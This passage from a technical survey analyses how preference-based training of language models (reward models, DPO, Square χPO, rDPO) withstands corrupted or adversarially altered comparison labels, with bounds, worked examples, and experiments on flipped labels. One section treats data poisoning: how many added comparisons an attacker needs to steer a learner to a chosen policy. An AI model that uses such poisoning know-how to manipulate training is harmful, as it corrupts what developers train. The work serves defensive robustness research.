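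The guarantee depends on the size of the policy class only through its logarithm. For log-linear policies with d features, a term of roughly d replaces log |Π|, and other infinite classes need a similar measure of complexity.

The class must also contain the policy that is best under the combined penalty. If it does not, Weng and colleagues note that the bound grows by an approximation error term. Both theorems also assume that the two responses in each pair are sampled independently from the reference policy. As stated, they do not cover the many preference datasets that contain responses from other models.

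### Why the error can be proportional to ε

The proof reduces to a least-squares problem. For each comparison, let p* be the true probability that the second response wins and p̃ the probability after Huber corruption. Because each label comes from the bad distribution with probability ε, p̃ differs from p* by at most ε.

With unlimited data, the learner finds the function p̂ in its class that is closest to p̃ in mean square. The true p* is also in the class, so p̂ is at least as close to p̃ as p* is. Writing ‖·‖ for the root-mean-square over comparisons,

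‖p̂ − p*‖ ≤ ‖p̂ − p̃‖ + ‖p̃ − p*‖ ≤ 2ε.

A finite sample adds an error of order √(log(|Π|/δ)/N). Dividing by the smallest slope of the logistic function converts the error in probabilities into an error e in reward differences. The χPO argument then converts e into a suboptimality gap.

The bound on the squared error in the 2025 proof contains, up to a constant, the average of (p̂ − p*)·(p̃ − p*). Zhou and colleagues bounded the first factor by a constant, which gives a squared error of order ε and so an error of order √ε. Keeping that factor instead gives ‖p̂ − p*‖² ≤ cε·‖p̂ − p*‖ for some constant c, and hence an error of order ε. Zhou and colleagues had suggested in their discussion section that such an improvement was possible.

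Weng and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic loss has a comparable guarantee under Huber corruption, since that loss is unbounded. With bounded rewards and unlimited data, a similar argument works. The fitted p̂ then minimizes the average KL divergence from p̃, which is at most κε² for the true p*. Since this divergence is at least 2(p̃ − p̂)²,

‖p̂ − p*‖ ≤ (1 + √(κ/2))·ε.

If reward differences can reach 5, κ is about 150, so the bound is 9.7ε instead of 2ε. The squared loss therefore improves the constant but not the rate in ε. Weng and colleagues prove that when labels are flipped at random with a known probability, a logarithmic loss on the noisy label matches the squared loss even for general classes.

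### Does the learner have to know ε?

Weng and colleagues describe Square χPO as adaptive because ε is not an input, and ε is not in the loss. But the theorem shows only that a suitable β exists. The β in the proof is proportional to the estimation error e, which includes the effect of corruption, and also depends on C*. The learner knows neither e nor C*.

A simplified form of the bound shows what happens if the learner ignores corruption:

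e√C* + βC* + e²/β.

Suppose sampling contributes 0.001 to e and corruption contributes 0.01. A learner that chooses β for the full error of 0.011 gets a bound of 0.033√C*, while one that chooses β for the sampling error alone gets 0.133√C*. With 100 times as much data, the sampling error falls to 0.0001, and a learner that reduces β to match gets a bound of about 1.03√C*, almost eight times the 0.133√C* above. The usual practice of weakening the penalty as the dataset grows is therefore unsafe unless β stays at least of order ε/√C*, and ensuring this requires an upper bound on ε.

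### When the adversary chooses the records

The linear rate depends on p̃ staying within ε of p* for every comparison. A strong adversary can violate this condition by concentrating its changes, as in the rare-feature example. If it rewrites every label on a subject that makes up a fraction ε of the prompts, the root-mean-square error can again reach about √ε.

Weng and colleagues name stronger, adaptive corruption as an open problem for general function classes. They do allow a limited form of it in online training, where the learner collects new comparisons and the bad distribution in each round may depend on earlier rounds. In offline training, the bounded loss is enough for a weaker guarantee, even if the adversary rewrites prompts and responses as well as labels:

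- The fit p̂ has a total squared loss no larger than that of p* on the corrupted dataset.
- Restoring the εN altered records changes the difference between the two totals by at most 2εN, because every loss lies between 0 and 1.
- On the clean dataset, the total loss of p̂ therefore exceeds that of p* by at most 2εN. For large N, this excess is close to N·‖p̂ − p*‖².

The error in probabilities is then at most about √(2ε), which is 0.14 at ε = 1%, compared with 0.02 under Huber corruption. The bound on sampling error holds for all policies in the class at once, so it does not matter that the adversary sees the data first. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the gap is of order K√ε plus the usual sampling term.

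Other recent work on adversarially chosen label flips also assumes linearity. Yang and colleagues prove their guarantees for log-linear policies and test small nonlinear ones only in preliminary experiments. In a nonlinear policy, a flip's effect on the gradient changes during training, so Trim-K's initial ranking can become wrong.

### Preferences that go in circles

Annotators may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can describe such preferences, and no single response is best. A common goal instead is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. If annotators always follow these preferences, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any opponent, while a policy that always gives A loses every comparison with C.

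Let ℓ(π, π′) be the probability that π beats π′ minus the probability that it loses. The theorems bound the duality gap

max over π of ℓ(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂, π),

which is zero for a minimax winner. Because ℓ changes sign when the two policies swap places, the gap is twice the advantage of the strongest opponent.

Covering one target policy is no longer enough. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the reference policy covers a minimax winner well, with no response more than twice as likely under the winner as under the reference policy. Every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of these problems, however many clean comparisons it receives. This is because, as in games with several agents, the data must also show how the policy fares against alternatives.

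The iterative version of Square χPO first fits a model of the preference probabilities by least squares, without assuming a reward function, and then trains by self-play. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated advantage over a response from the current policy, and the learner updates the policy with the combined χ² and KL penalty. At the end, it picks the policy from a random round. Self-play uses m unlabelled pairs, so corrupted labels affect only the preference model.

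For every C ≥ 1, Zhou and colleagues bound the duality gap under Huber corruption by order

s(C) + C·[ M·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + √(log(|𝓛||Π|/δ)/N) + √(ε·log(|Π|/δ)) ].

Here 𝓛 is the class of preference models, which must contain the true one, and M now limits the values in the self-play regression. The term s(C) is how much better the strongest opponent does against π̂ than the strongest opponent whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. The data must therefore cover an opponent nearly as strong as the strongest, but need not cover all policies.

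Weng and colleagues' improved least-squares bound also applies to the preference model. The corruption term then becomes ε·√(log(|Π|/δ)) if the learner adjusts the number of rounds and β. Both values depend on ε in the proof, so this version also needs an upper limit on the corruption.

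## How close are the bounds to the best possible, and are they informative?

An upper bound on the suboptimality gap can be large because the proof is loose or because the adversary can do that much harm, and lower bounds help to tell which. No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to ε and to the number of features. Whether a loss of order √ε is also unavoidable depends on how one measures coverage.

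### A loss that no algorithm avoids

Zhang and colleagues prove their lower bound for offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. For every algorithm and every way of collecting the data, there is a linear Markov decision process in which the algorithm, with probability at least 1/4, returns a policy worse than the best one by order dHε. This holds even if the data have full coverage, the learner chooses in advance how to collect them, and the adversary alters only rewards.

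The proof builds on the earlier attack on the rarest state–action pair. It compares two problems with the same transitions, in which every pair has its own feature. In both, one known action gives a reward of 1 with probability dε/2. The rarest pair, which appears in at most 1/d of the records, gives no reward in one problem and a reward of 1 with probability dε in the other. In the second problem, the data therefore contain only about εN positive rewards for this pair, and the adversary can erase them all. The two datasets then look the same, but the best policies differ, so every algorithm fails on at least one of the problems. A policy collects the misjudged reward in most of the H steps, which explains the factor H.

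By the lower bound, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible once d reaches about 1/ε, which for 100 features means ε = 1%. In robust mean estimation, by contrast, the error need not grow with the dimension. Under uniform coverage that is as even as possible, the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues is of order H³dε, which exceeds the lower bound only by powers of H.

The factor d also appears with comparison data. Suppose each comparison is between a response with one of d features and the same standard response. Some feature appears in at most 1/d of the comparisons, so the adversary can move its win rate by dε. The adversary can then make the win rate 50% whether the feature's reward is t or −t, where t is at least 4dε because the inverse logistic function has slope 4 at one half. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so it loses at least t/2 in one of them. With ten features and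 ε = 1%, t is 0.41 and the loss is at least 0.2.

The factor H does not carry over as directly. Annotators judge whole trajectories, so altered labels shift the estimated total reward, and when preference probabilities are near one half, this shift is about 4dε regardless of the number of steps. An adversary who also rewrites trajectories can restore the factor H by changing where a rarely recorded action appears to lead. This shifts the estimated probability of reaching a good state by order dε, and staying in that state can be worth order H.

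Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, prove a lower bound for comparisons themselves, but in an online setting. In each of T rounds the learner chooses two options, and an adversary who sees the pair and the true label may flip up to εT labels in total. The average loss per round is then at least of order

κ·(d/√T + dε),

and their algorithm matches this up to logarithms. The proof uses a link function with the same small slope everywhere, so it does not show that κ is unavoidable for the logistic function.

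The rate here is linear in ε without any coverage condition because the learner chooses what to compare. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions where its estimates are uncertain, and it can keep collecting comparisons in those directions. An offline learner can also reduce the weights, but it cannot collect more data.

### Corruption at random and at chosen positions

Linear regression shows where √ε comes from. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies responses that are linear in known features, with noise of standard deviation γ and true values between −R and R, and measures the mean squared error of the predictions on clean data.

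| What the adversary may do | Unavoidable squared error |
|---|---|
| Alter responses at random positions | ε²γ² |
| Alter responses at positions it chooses | εR² |
| Alter features and responses at random positions | εR² |

For random positions, there is also an algorithm that comes within a logarithmic factor of ε²γ² when the dataset is large. With ε = 1% and R = γ = 1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.01 in the first row and 0.1 in the others.

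An example proves the case where the adversary chooses which records to corrupt. Suppose the only feature is 1 in a share ε of the records and 0 elsewhere, and its coefficient is either R or −R. The adversary rewrites the response in every record where the feature is 1, so the learner cannot tell whether the coefficient is R or −R. In preference learning, the bounds also depend on whether the adversary chooses the records. Under Huber label corruption, the squared loss gave an error in probabilities proportional to ε, while the bound for a strong adversary was proportional to √ε.

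Most proofs for weak coverage bound the root-mean-square error on the data, then multiply it by √C to bound the policy's loss. The regression result shows that this error cannot be smaller than order √ε against chosen corruption, but it does not show the same for the loss. If the target policy uses the feature only as often as it appears in the data, C is 1 and the loss from a wrong coefficient is at most of order εR. If the policy always uses the feature, the loss can be of order R, but C is then 1/ε, so Cε and √(Cε) are both 1. The example therefore cannot distinguish a loss of order Cε from one of order √(Cε).

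Zhang and colleagues left this gap open for observed rewards. Nika and colleagues, who study preference data with several agents, also call it an open question whether weaker coverage forces a rate worse than linear.

### Separate features do not force √ε

Consider a one-step problem in which a response is either the standard one or has exactly one of d features. Feature i changes the reward by θᵢ, which lies between −R and R. A share pᵢ of the comparisons sets a response with feature i against the standard response, and the target policy uses feature i with probability qᵢ. The relative condition number C is then the largest ratio qᵢ/pᵢ. If the dataset is large enough to ignore sampling error, and the adversary alters only labels, a bound follows in four steps:

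1. The adversary can alter at most a share min(1, ε/pᵢ) of the comparisons for feature i, so it moves the win rate by at most that amount.
2. If the learner keeps its estimate between −R and R, the error in θᵢ is at most κ·min(1, ε/pᵢ).
3. A pessimistic learner subtracts this amount from each estimated reward and picks the policy that then looks best. Only the target policy's penalties enter the bound, so the gap is at most 2κ·Σ qᵢ·min(1, ε/pᵢ).
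4. Since qᵢ is at most Cpᵢ, each term of the sum is at most Cε. The gap is therefore at most 2κCdε.

This is linear in ε. An adversary who also rewrites features can change the observed shares, but a penalty based on the observed shares is at most twice as large, so the rate stays the same.

The factor d is unnecessary. Separate penalties allow for an adversary who spends its whole budget on every feature at once, although it has only εN changes in total. If ŵᵢ is the observed win rate, the learner can instead keep every parameter vector with

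Σ pᵢ·|σ(θᵢ) − ŵᵢ| ≤ ε

and plan for the worst of them. Any two vectors in this set differ by at most 2ε in the same weighted sum, which bounds the gap by 2κCε. This agrees with the lower bound. If all d features are equally common and the target policy always uses one of them, C equals d, and the unavoidable loss is of order dε.

### Coarser measures of coverage do

The calculation relies on the assumption that the target policy uses the same responses as those in the data. With linear features, the learner can also extrapolate to responses that are not in the data, and C can then be small even though the adversary controls all the relevant evidence.

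Suppose there is one feature, whose parameter θ is either 1 or −1, and ε = 1%. Each prompt has a standard response with feature 0 and an optional response, whose feature is 1 for 4% of prompts and 0.2 for the rest. The recorded pairs include the optional response only for the 4% of prompts where its feature is 1. The average squared feature difference is 0.04 in the data and at most 0.0784 under any policy, so C is below 2 for every policy.

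The adversary can bring the win rate to 50% in both cases by altering 23.1% of the informative comparisons, or 0.92% of the dataset. The best policy always gives the optional response if θ is 1, which earns 0.232 more than the standard one, and never gives it if θ is −1. A learner that cannot distinguish the two cases loses at least 0.116 in one of them.

The same construction works for any ε up to 25%, with an informative share of 4ε and a feature of 2√ε for the other prompts. Every policy still has C below 2, and the loss is at least √ε. A bound on the relative condition number alone therefore cannot guarantee a linear rate, even if it holds for every policy. The average ratio that defines concentrability has a similar weakness. The coefficient can be only about 2 even when the target policy gives a response √ε of the time and the data contain it only ε of the time.

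For a fixed dataset with finitely many features, the loss becomes proportional to ε once ε is small enough. The data then vary by much more than ε in every direction in which they vary at all, so the argument for uniform coverage applies within those directions. But the constant of proportionality can be very large, and its size cannot be determined from C.

Nika and colleagues appear to prove otherwise in their work on two-player games with observed rewards. They state linear rates under weak coverage both when features are clean and when the adversary corrupts features but no feature vector is too short. Both theorems apply the regression estimator of Chen and colleagues to an adversary who inspects the data and chooses which records to corrupt. The estimator's guarantee requires clean features and corruption at random positions, and the lower bounds in the table rule out extending it.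 The proofs therefore support a linear rate only for rewards and next states corrupted at random positions.

### What it costs not to know ε

Under uniform coverage, a learner that does not know ε can treat the data as clean and still have error at most of order ε/ξ. Zhang and colleagues prove that under weaker coverage, no algorithm that does not know ε can both learn the best policy from clean data and withstand corruption.

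Their example has two actions. The first appears in a share ε of the records, always with reward 1, and the second has reward 1 in half of its records. If the data are clean, the first action is better by 1/2. Alternatively, the first action's true reward may be 0 and the adversary may have rewritten all its records. An algorithm whose loss vanishes on clean data has to choose the first action, so it loses 1/2 if the data are corrupted. C is finite in both cases.

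Suppose 2% of the comparisons show a rare feature, the option with that feature wins 73.1% of them, and the corrupted fraction ε may be 0 or 1%. If the data are clean, the feature's parameter is 1. The parameter could also be −1, with a true win rate of 26.9%, because an adversary can raise that rate to 73.1% by altering 0.92% of the dataset. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. A learner that trusts the data takes an action with the feature and loses 1 if the parameter is −1, while one that guards against 1% corruption declines the action and forgoes 1 if the data are clean.

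An online learner could try the doubtful action more often, but it faces a milder version of the same choice. Di and colleagues let the learner set a limit on how many flipped labels it tolerates. The regret (the total loss over all rounds) grows with this limit, and the guarantee fails if the true number of flips is larger. Over T rounds, a limit of √T leaves the regret's order of magnitude unchanged. For a million rounds, that limit is 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels. They also cite a proof that no algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data can guarantee low regret against corruption of a larger order than √T.

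### The bounds in numbers

The rates in ε alone are misleading at moderate levels of corruption. The table sets all other quantities to 1 and δ to 5%.

| Factor | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε·exp(√log(1/(2δε))) | 0.14 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| √ε | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At ε = 1%, the near-linear factor is larger than √ε, and it is smaller only when ε is below about 0.36%. The simpler argument for bounded features replaces this factor with ε.

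The powers of H and d matter more. When H = d = 10, the length limits on features and parameters allow a policy to earn at most H√d, or about 32. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the maximum is 10. The next table shows how small ε must be for the bounds of Mandal and colleagues to fall below these values. In the table, κ, C, ν and the constants are set to 1, and ξ is set to its largest possible value, 0.126.

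| Term in the bound | Below 32 if ε is under | Below 10 if ε is under |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage, planning: H³ε/ξ | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| Uniform coverage, reward: √(Hd)·(ε/ξ)·exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))) | 0.002% | 0.0005% |
| Finite C, square-root term: H²d√ε | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Finite C, both terms together | 0.03% | 0.0015% |
| Primal-dual planner: H²d^(3/2)√ε | 0.01% | 0.001% |

In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, 0.01% is one record. Part of the problem is that the proofs are loose. For instance, removing the unnecessary factor d from the primal-dual bound raises its two thresholds to 1% and 0.1%. But even the lower bound of dHε, with its constant set to 1, reaches 10 at ε = 10%, so no proof could make such guarantees useful at very high levels of corruption.

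In one-step problems, the powers of H drop out of the bounds, and the range of rewards then matters most. For C = 25, the next table shows the corruption at which a bound reaches R, the largest possible reward difference.

| R | κ√(Cε) reaches R at | κCε reaches R at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.79% |
| 2 | 0.18% | 0.84% |
| 5 | 0.0044% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.0000008% | 0.0018% |

The rare-feature example shows how loose each bound is. If 4% of comparisons show the feature, C is 25, and an adversary with ε = 0.1% can lower the estimate from 1 to 0.88, an error of 0.12. With R = 1, the linear bound κCε is 0.13 and the square-root bound κ√(Cε) is 0.80. The linear bound is almost exact here because the feature has the same size in the data and in the target policy's responses.

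### When there are more features than records

Modern models often have more features than the dataset has records, in which case bounds that grow with d are useless. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner does not know which. The learner observes rewards, and a strong adversary may rewrite an ε share of the trajectories. For large N, their bounds depend on d only through logarithms:

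- under uniform coverage, the gap is of order H³s√ε/ξ;
- if the data cover only the target policy, it is of order H³√(Csε) with a regression method that is too slow for large problems, and H³√(Cs)·ε^(1/4) with a fast one.

Here C needs to bound the coverage ratio only for directions that involve at most 2s features. If there is one step, C = 1, ε = 1%, and s = 10 of the d = 10,000 features are relevant, then √(sε) is 0.32 and √(dε) is 10, so only the sparse bound is informative for rewards between 0 and 1. With ten steps, the factor H³ makes the sparse bound uninformative too.

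Tran and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for uncertain actions does not suit this setting. The planner computes a penalty separately for every state and action, and because the relevant features are unknown, it must use the worst set of 2s features each time. In their example, where feature vectors consist of random zeros and ones, this makes the average squared penalty about twice what it would be for one fixed set. A factor of two is minor, but if each action has its own feature and all are equally common, the factor is d/(2s), or 500 in the example with 10,000 features.

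To avoid separate penalties, they fix a policy and find the lowest value at the starting state that the data allow for it. The learner improves the policy step by step, repeating this calculation each time. The calculation requires a search over sparse parameter vectors, for which they know of no polynomial-time algorithm. The version with the fast regression method also needs this search.

Sparsity does not remove the lower bound of order dε either. The two problems in its proof differ in the reward of a single state–action pair, and at most two pairs have nonzero reward. In a one-step problem, the reward therefore depends on only two features. A policy that always uses the rarest feature can still lose order dε, because C is then at least d. The sparse bounds help when many features vary together in the data, so each record carries information about all of them.

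## Which is easier to protect: a reward model or direct optimization?

In one-step problems, the usual model of language-model training, the two routes can produce the same policy. Suppose both use the same features and reference policy, and the reward route ends by maximizing the fitted reward r̂ minus β times the KL divergence. The resulting policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β). DPO solves the same logistic regression and produces the same policy, whether or not the data are corrupted. In the one-feature example with β = 1, both routes choose the better response 63.1% of the time after strong corruption of 10% of the labels.

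Fitting a separate reward model does not by itself make the learner easier or harder to corrupt. Reward modeling and direct optimization differ in robustness when the learner uses the fitted reward in another way, such as for pessimistic planning, or when the two approaches fit different classes of functions. The published guarantees differ far more than these factors explain, mostly because they assume different adversaries.

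### The guarantees for one step

With H = 1 there are no transitions to estimate, so most of the planning error disappears from the bounds of Mandal and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues say these bounds scale as ε^(1/4) in the one-step case when the relative condition number C is finite. But as explained earlier, a one-step learner can avoid the fourth root of ε, which makes the main corruption term κ√(Cε)·d^(1/4).

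The table omits constants, logarithms and coverage factors.

| Method | Adversary | Data must cover | Function class | Rate in ε and N | Must the learner know ε? | Practical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed fit, greedy | Strong, labels and features | Every feature direction | Linear reward | ε^(1−o(1)) + 1/√N | Yes | Only with few features |
| Likelihood set, pessimistic | Strong, labels and features | Target policy | Linear reward | √ε + 1/√N | Yes | With frozen features |
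| Plain maximum likelihood, greedy | Strong, labels only | Every feature direction | Linear reward | ε + 1/√N | No | Yes |
| Plain maximum likelihood, pessimistic | Strong, labels only | Target policy | Linear reward | √ε + 1/√N | Yes | With frozen features |
| rDPO | Random flips | Every policy in the class | Log-linear policy | 1/√N | Yes | Yes |
| DPO with bounded parameters | Strong, labels only | Every policy in the class | Log-linear policy | √ε + 1/√N | No | Yes |
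| Square χPO | Huber, labels only | Target policy | General policy class | ε + 1/√N | To choose β safely | Yes |

The trimmed fit and the likelihood set come from Mandal and colleagues, rDPO comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, and the analysis of plain maximum likelihood and DPO comes from Zhou and colleagues. For Square χPO, the table uses the improved rate from Weng and colleagues. It leaves out Trim-K and Reliability-Weighted DPO because their theorems do not bound the loss in true reward.

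These rates can't be used to rank the methods because they assume different adversaries. rDPO has no lasting error in the table only because its adversary flips labels at random with a known probability. Against a strong adversary, its correction can increase the error. Even with the method fixed, strong label corruption caused about twice the error of random flips at the same ε in the one-feature example.

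### One adversary for all

Comparing the methods under the same adversary is fairer. Huber label corruption changes the probability of each label by at most ε. For large N, this shifts the average gradient of the logistic loss in any direction v by at most ε times the root-mean-square of xᵀv, where x is the feature difference. The loss has curvature of at least Σ_diff/κ, so the parameter error, measured in the norm of Σ_diff, is at most κε. The corresponding bound for a strong label adversary was of order κ√ε.

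Inserting this error into the earlier bounds gives the following corruption terms:

| Method | Gap under Huber label corruption | Coverage factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, pessimistic | κε√C | Target policy only |
| DPO, log-linear policies | κBε√C_Π | Every policy in the class |
| Square χPO | e^(2R)·(M/R)·ε√C* | Target policy only |

Here B is a bound on the length of the policy parameters, R on the true rewards, and M on the differences in implicit reward. C* is the target policy's concentrability. All three terms are linear in ε, so Square χPO's apparent advantage over DPO in rate came from being analyzed against a weaker adversary, but it keeps its advantage in coverage.

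The proof technique can affect the bound as much as the adversary does. Suppose there are 100 features, the data are ideally balanced, reward differences are at most 1, ε = 0.01% and δ = 5%. Mandal and colleagues' theorem for uniform coverage, with its unspecified constant set to 1, bounds the gap by about 11, even though no policy can lose more than 1. The shorter argument for bounded features gives about 0.10 against the same adversary, and about 0.05 if the adversary can change only labels.

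### What a separate reward model adds

Pessimism is the clearest advantage of using a reward model. Assuming B is of order √d, Zhou and colleagues call the coverage factor the key and only difference between their guarantees for the two approaches. But they compare a pessimistic reward learner with a DPO learner that has no pessimistic step. Their greedy reward learner needs data that vary in every direction.

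In the rare-feature example, suppose the true parameter is −1 and the adversary raises the estimate to 0.08. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, DPO gives the harmful response 69% of the time when the feature matters. On clean data, it would almost never do so. Optimizing a learned reward model with the same KL penalty gives the same result. A pessimistic learner still avoids the harmful response.

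Training a separate reward model also lets the learner make this choice after fitting. If it later suspects more corruption, it can widen the confidence set without retraining the reward model. It can also compare policies against a different reference policy in the same way. DPO combines the reward estimate with one reference policy and one value of β during training.

Standard language-model training uses few of these options. It usually fits one reward model and applies a KL penalty, without a confidence set, so the guarantees for pessimistic learners do not apply. However, Song and colleagues showed that sampling from the policy during training reduces the coverage that the data must provide.

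Tasks with many steps also favour the reward route, because a reward can take fewer parameters to describe than a policy. In a maze with 100 squares and a reward only at the exit, a reward model may need one parameter, while a policy has to specify a direction in each of the other 99 squares. A planner can work out those directions from the transitions, but relying on the transitions gives an adversary who alters trajectories a second way to cause harm.

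*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to multi-step tasks, but only for deterministic transitions. This version learns how often a policy visits each state and action, rather than the policy's action probabilities. Deterministic transitions simplify the terms that link one state to the next, so the loss can compare two recorded trajectories directly. The analysis assumes clean data. None of the direct methods in the table has a corruption guarantee for multi-step tasks.

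### What direct training adds

Direct optimization methods such as DPO, rDPO and Square χPO each minimize one loss over the recorded comparisons, so they need no planner and no search for the least favourable reward. Square χPO is also pessimistic, and it has a guarantee for general policy classes, while the reward-based guarantees in the table require linear rewards.

However, a reward model could have a similar guarantee if the learner fits a general class of reward functions with the squared loss on preference probabilities. The least-squares argument for Square χPO does not depend on whether the fitted function comes from a reward model or a policy, so its error bound of 2ε for the fitted probabilities also applies.

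The learner can then keep every reward function whose probabilities lie within 2ε of the fit and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that policy's gap is at most about 4κε√C*. This bound uses the same kind of coverage as Square χPO's and has the same rate, but the learner must know an upper bound on ε and solve a hard search over both policies and reward functions. Square χPO's advantage is therefore that it replaces this search with a single training run.

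The published guarantees for the direct methods in the table cover altered labels but not altered responses. This too has more to do with what the authors set out to prove than with the methods:

- **Log-linear DPO.** Under uniform coverage, the argument for bounded features limits the error of the shared logistic regression even when an adversary replaces responses. The resulting error in DPO's policy is of order κε/(βξ).
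- **Square χPO.** As shown earlier, its bounded loss gives a gap of order √ε even when a strong adversary rewrites whole records.

The rDPO correction also applies to two-stage training. Chowdhury and colleagues call this version robust PPO, after proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for the second stage.

### Do the routes differ on clean data?

The comparison by Nika and colleagues on clean data shows how features and the choice of β can make the routes look more different than they are. They study linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. Without constants and coverage factors, they bound the suboptimality gap by

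- βK + √(d_R/N) for the reward route;
- βK + d_P/(βN) for DPO.

Here K is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. Setting β to 0 removes the reward route's first term, but it would make DPO's second term grow without limit. DPO's best β is of order √(d_P/N), which makes its sampling term the same order. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, both routes have a sampling term of about 0.1.

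If β stays fixed, DPO's sampling term shrinks as 1/N, and Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better on large datasets. But with the same features and the same β, the two methods return the same policy, so the smaller bound holds for both. The faster rate comes from comparing the learned policy with the best policy under the KL penalty. In the penalized objective, the learned policy falls short of that optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from it. When the estimation error is small, this divergence grows with the square of the error.

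The same is true of corruption. In the one-feature example with β = 1, strong label corruption reduces the expected reward by 0.1 but the penalized objective by only 0.024. The corrupted policy stays closer to the reference, so a smaller penalty partly offsets the lower reward.

The number of features d also matters for corruption, since the unavoidable loss can be of order dε. If the policy needs ten times as many features as the reward, DPO may tolerate only a tenth as much corruption. In one-step problems, the learner can avoid this disadvantage by restricting DPO to policies proportional to π_ref·exp(θᵀφ), where φ contains only the reward features. DPO then fits no more parameters than a reward model would.

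Nika and colleagues also give convergence rates for gradient descent. Each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 1/N for the reward fit and 1 − β/N for DPO. The tenfold increase in steps that these rates suggest for DPO at β = 0.1 is an artefact of the bounds, because with shared features, a DPO step of size s/β² changes the implicit reward exactly as a step of size s changes the reward model.

### When the true reward is not linear

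Suppose no linear reward comes closer to the true one than some error m. Nika and colleagues show that this adds 2m to the bound for the reward route, however large the dataset. For DPO, they add the smaller of 2m and a term of order

β·KL(π_θ* ‖ π*),

where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy and π* the best policy of any kind, both under the penalized objective. They argue that DPO can make this term vanish by reducing β as N grows, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded.

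But reducing β also makes π* more extreme, so the divergence usually grows. Suppose two responses have identical features but true rewards of 0 and 1, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Every log-linear policy then chooses each response half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 below the maximum. The added term is 0.43 at β = 0.1 and 0.49 at β = 0.01, and it approaches 0.5 as β falls.

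DPO has an advantage if its features can express the true reward and the reward model's features cannot. Nika and colleagues assume that the best penalized policy is log-linear, which makes the true reward linear in the policy's features, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward model built on those features would therefore have no approximation error either.

### How many added comparisons can each route withstand?

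*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) bounds how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset, without altering the existing ones, to steer a standard, undefended learner to a chosen policy. Both the reward-model learner and the direct-optimization learner add a penalty of λ/2 times a squared parameter length to their training loss.

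Let n₀ be the number of existing comparisons and Δ the distance between the target and reference policies' parameters. Let ω be a reward parameter that makes the target policy optimal under the KL penalty. Ignoring rounding and the permitted error in the final policy, the one-step bounds are:

- DPO requires at least λΔ²/0.278 − n₀ added comparisons.
- The reward route requires at most (λ‖ω‖² + 2n₀‖ω‖)/0.278.

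Nika and colleagues conclude from these bounds that DPO becomes less susceptible to attack than the reward route as the target policy moves away from the reference. Suppose there are no existing data, λ = 1, β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. With shared features, ω has length βΔ = 1. After rounding, an attack on DPO requires at least 360 added comparisons, while an attack on the reward route requires at most 4.

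This 90-fold difference comes from the length penalties. DPO penalizes changes in the policy parameters, while the reward learner penalizes the reward parameters, which are β times as large. The same λ therefore gives the reward learner a penalty that is 1/β² = 100 times weaker. If the reward learner uses λ/β² instead, the two training problems are identical, and both routes need the same number of added comparisons.

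The bounds are much less informative when the attacker adds to an existing dataset. With 10,000 existing comparisons and λ = 1, the lower bound for DPO is zero or negative unless Δ exceeds about 53. For the reward route, the upper bound at ‖ω‖ = 1 is about 72,000 added comparisons, or about seven times the size of the original dataset. The attacker may need far fewer, since Nika and colleagues prove no matching lower bound for the reward route.

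## What have experiments shown?

Most experiments on corrupted preferences reverse labels at random, the weakest of the four corruption models. Only a few test corruption aimed at particular comparisons. Most of the experiments also train neural networks, which do not satisfy the theorems' assumption of linear features.

A simulation can meet that assumption. Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a large grid world with a linear parametrization, but their main text gives neither the design nor the results. They leave tests on language models to future work. Even in a modest grid world, their theorems would cover very little corruption. Suppose a 10-by-10 grid has four moves per square, each state–action pair has its own feature, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The guarantee for uniform coverage then holds only if at most 0.045% of comparisons are corrupted, or four in 10,000.

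### The corrected loss under random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO, their noise-corrected version of DPO, by training GPT2-large to write positive film reviews. They gave the model the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews and had it write four continuations of each. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept pairs of continuations whose scores differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training, and flipped each preference label with probability 40%.

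The comparison included two other direct methods, IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). The two-stage method trained a reward model and then optimized the policy with PPO.

| Method | Labels | Mean sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clean | 0.99 |
| DPO | 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 40% flipped | 0.83 |
| IPO | 40% flipped | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 40% flipped | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 40% flipped | 0.99 |
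| PPO | Clean | 0.99 |
| PPO | 40% flipped | 0.78 |
| Conservative PPO | 40% flipped | 0.87 |
| Robust PPO | 40% flipped | 0.94 |

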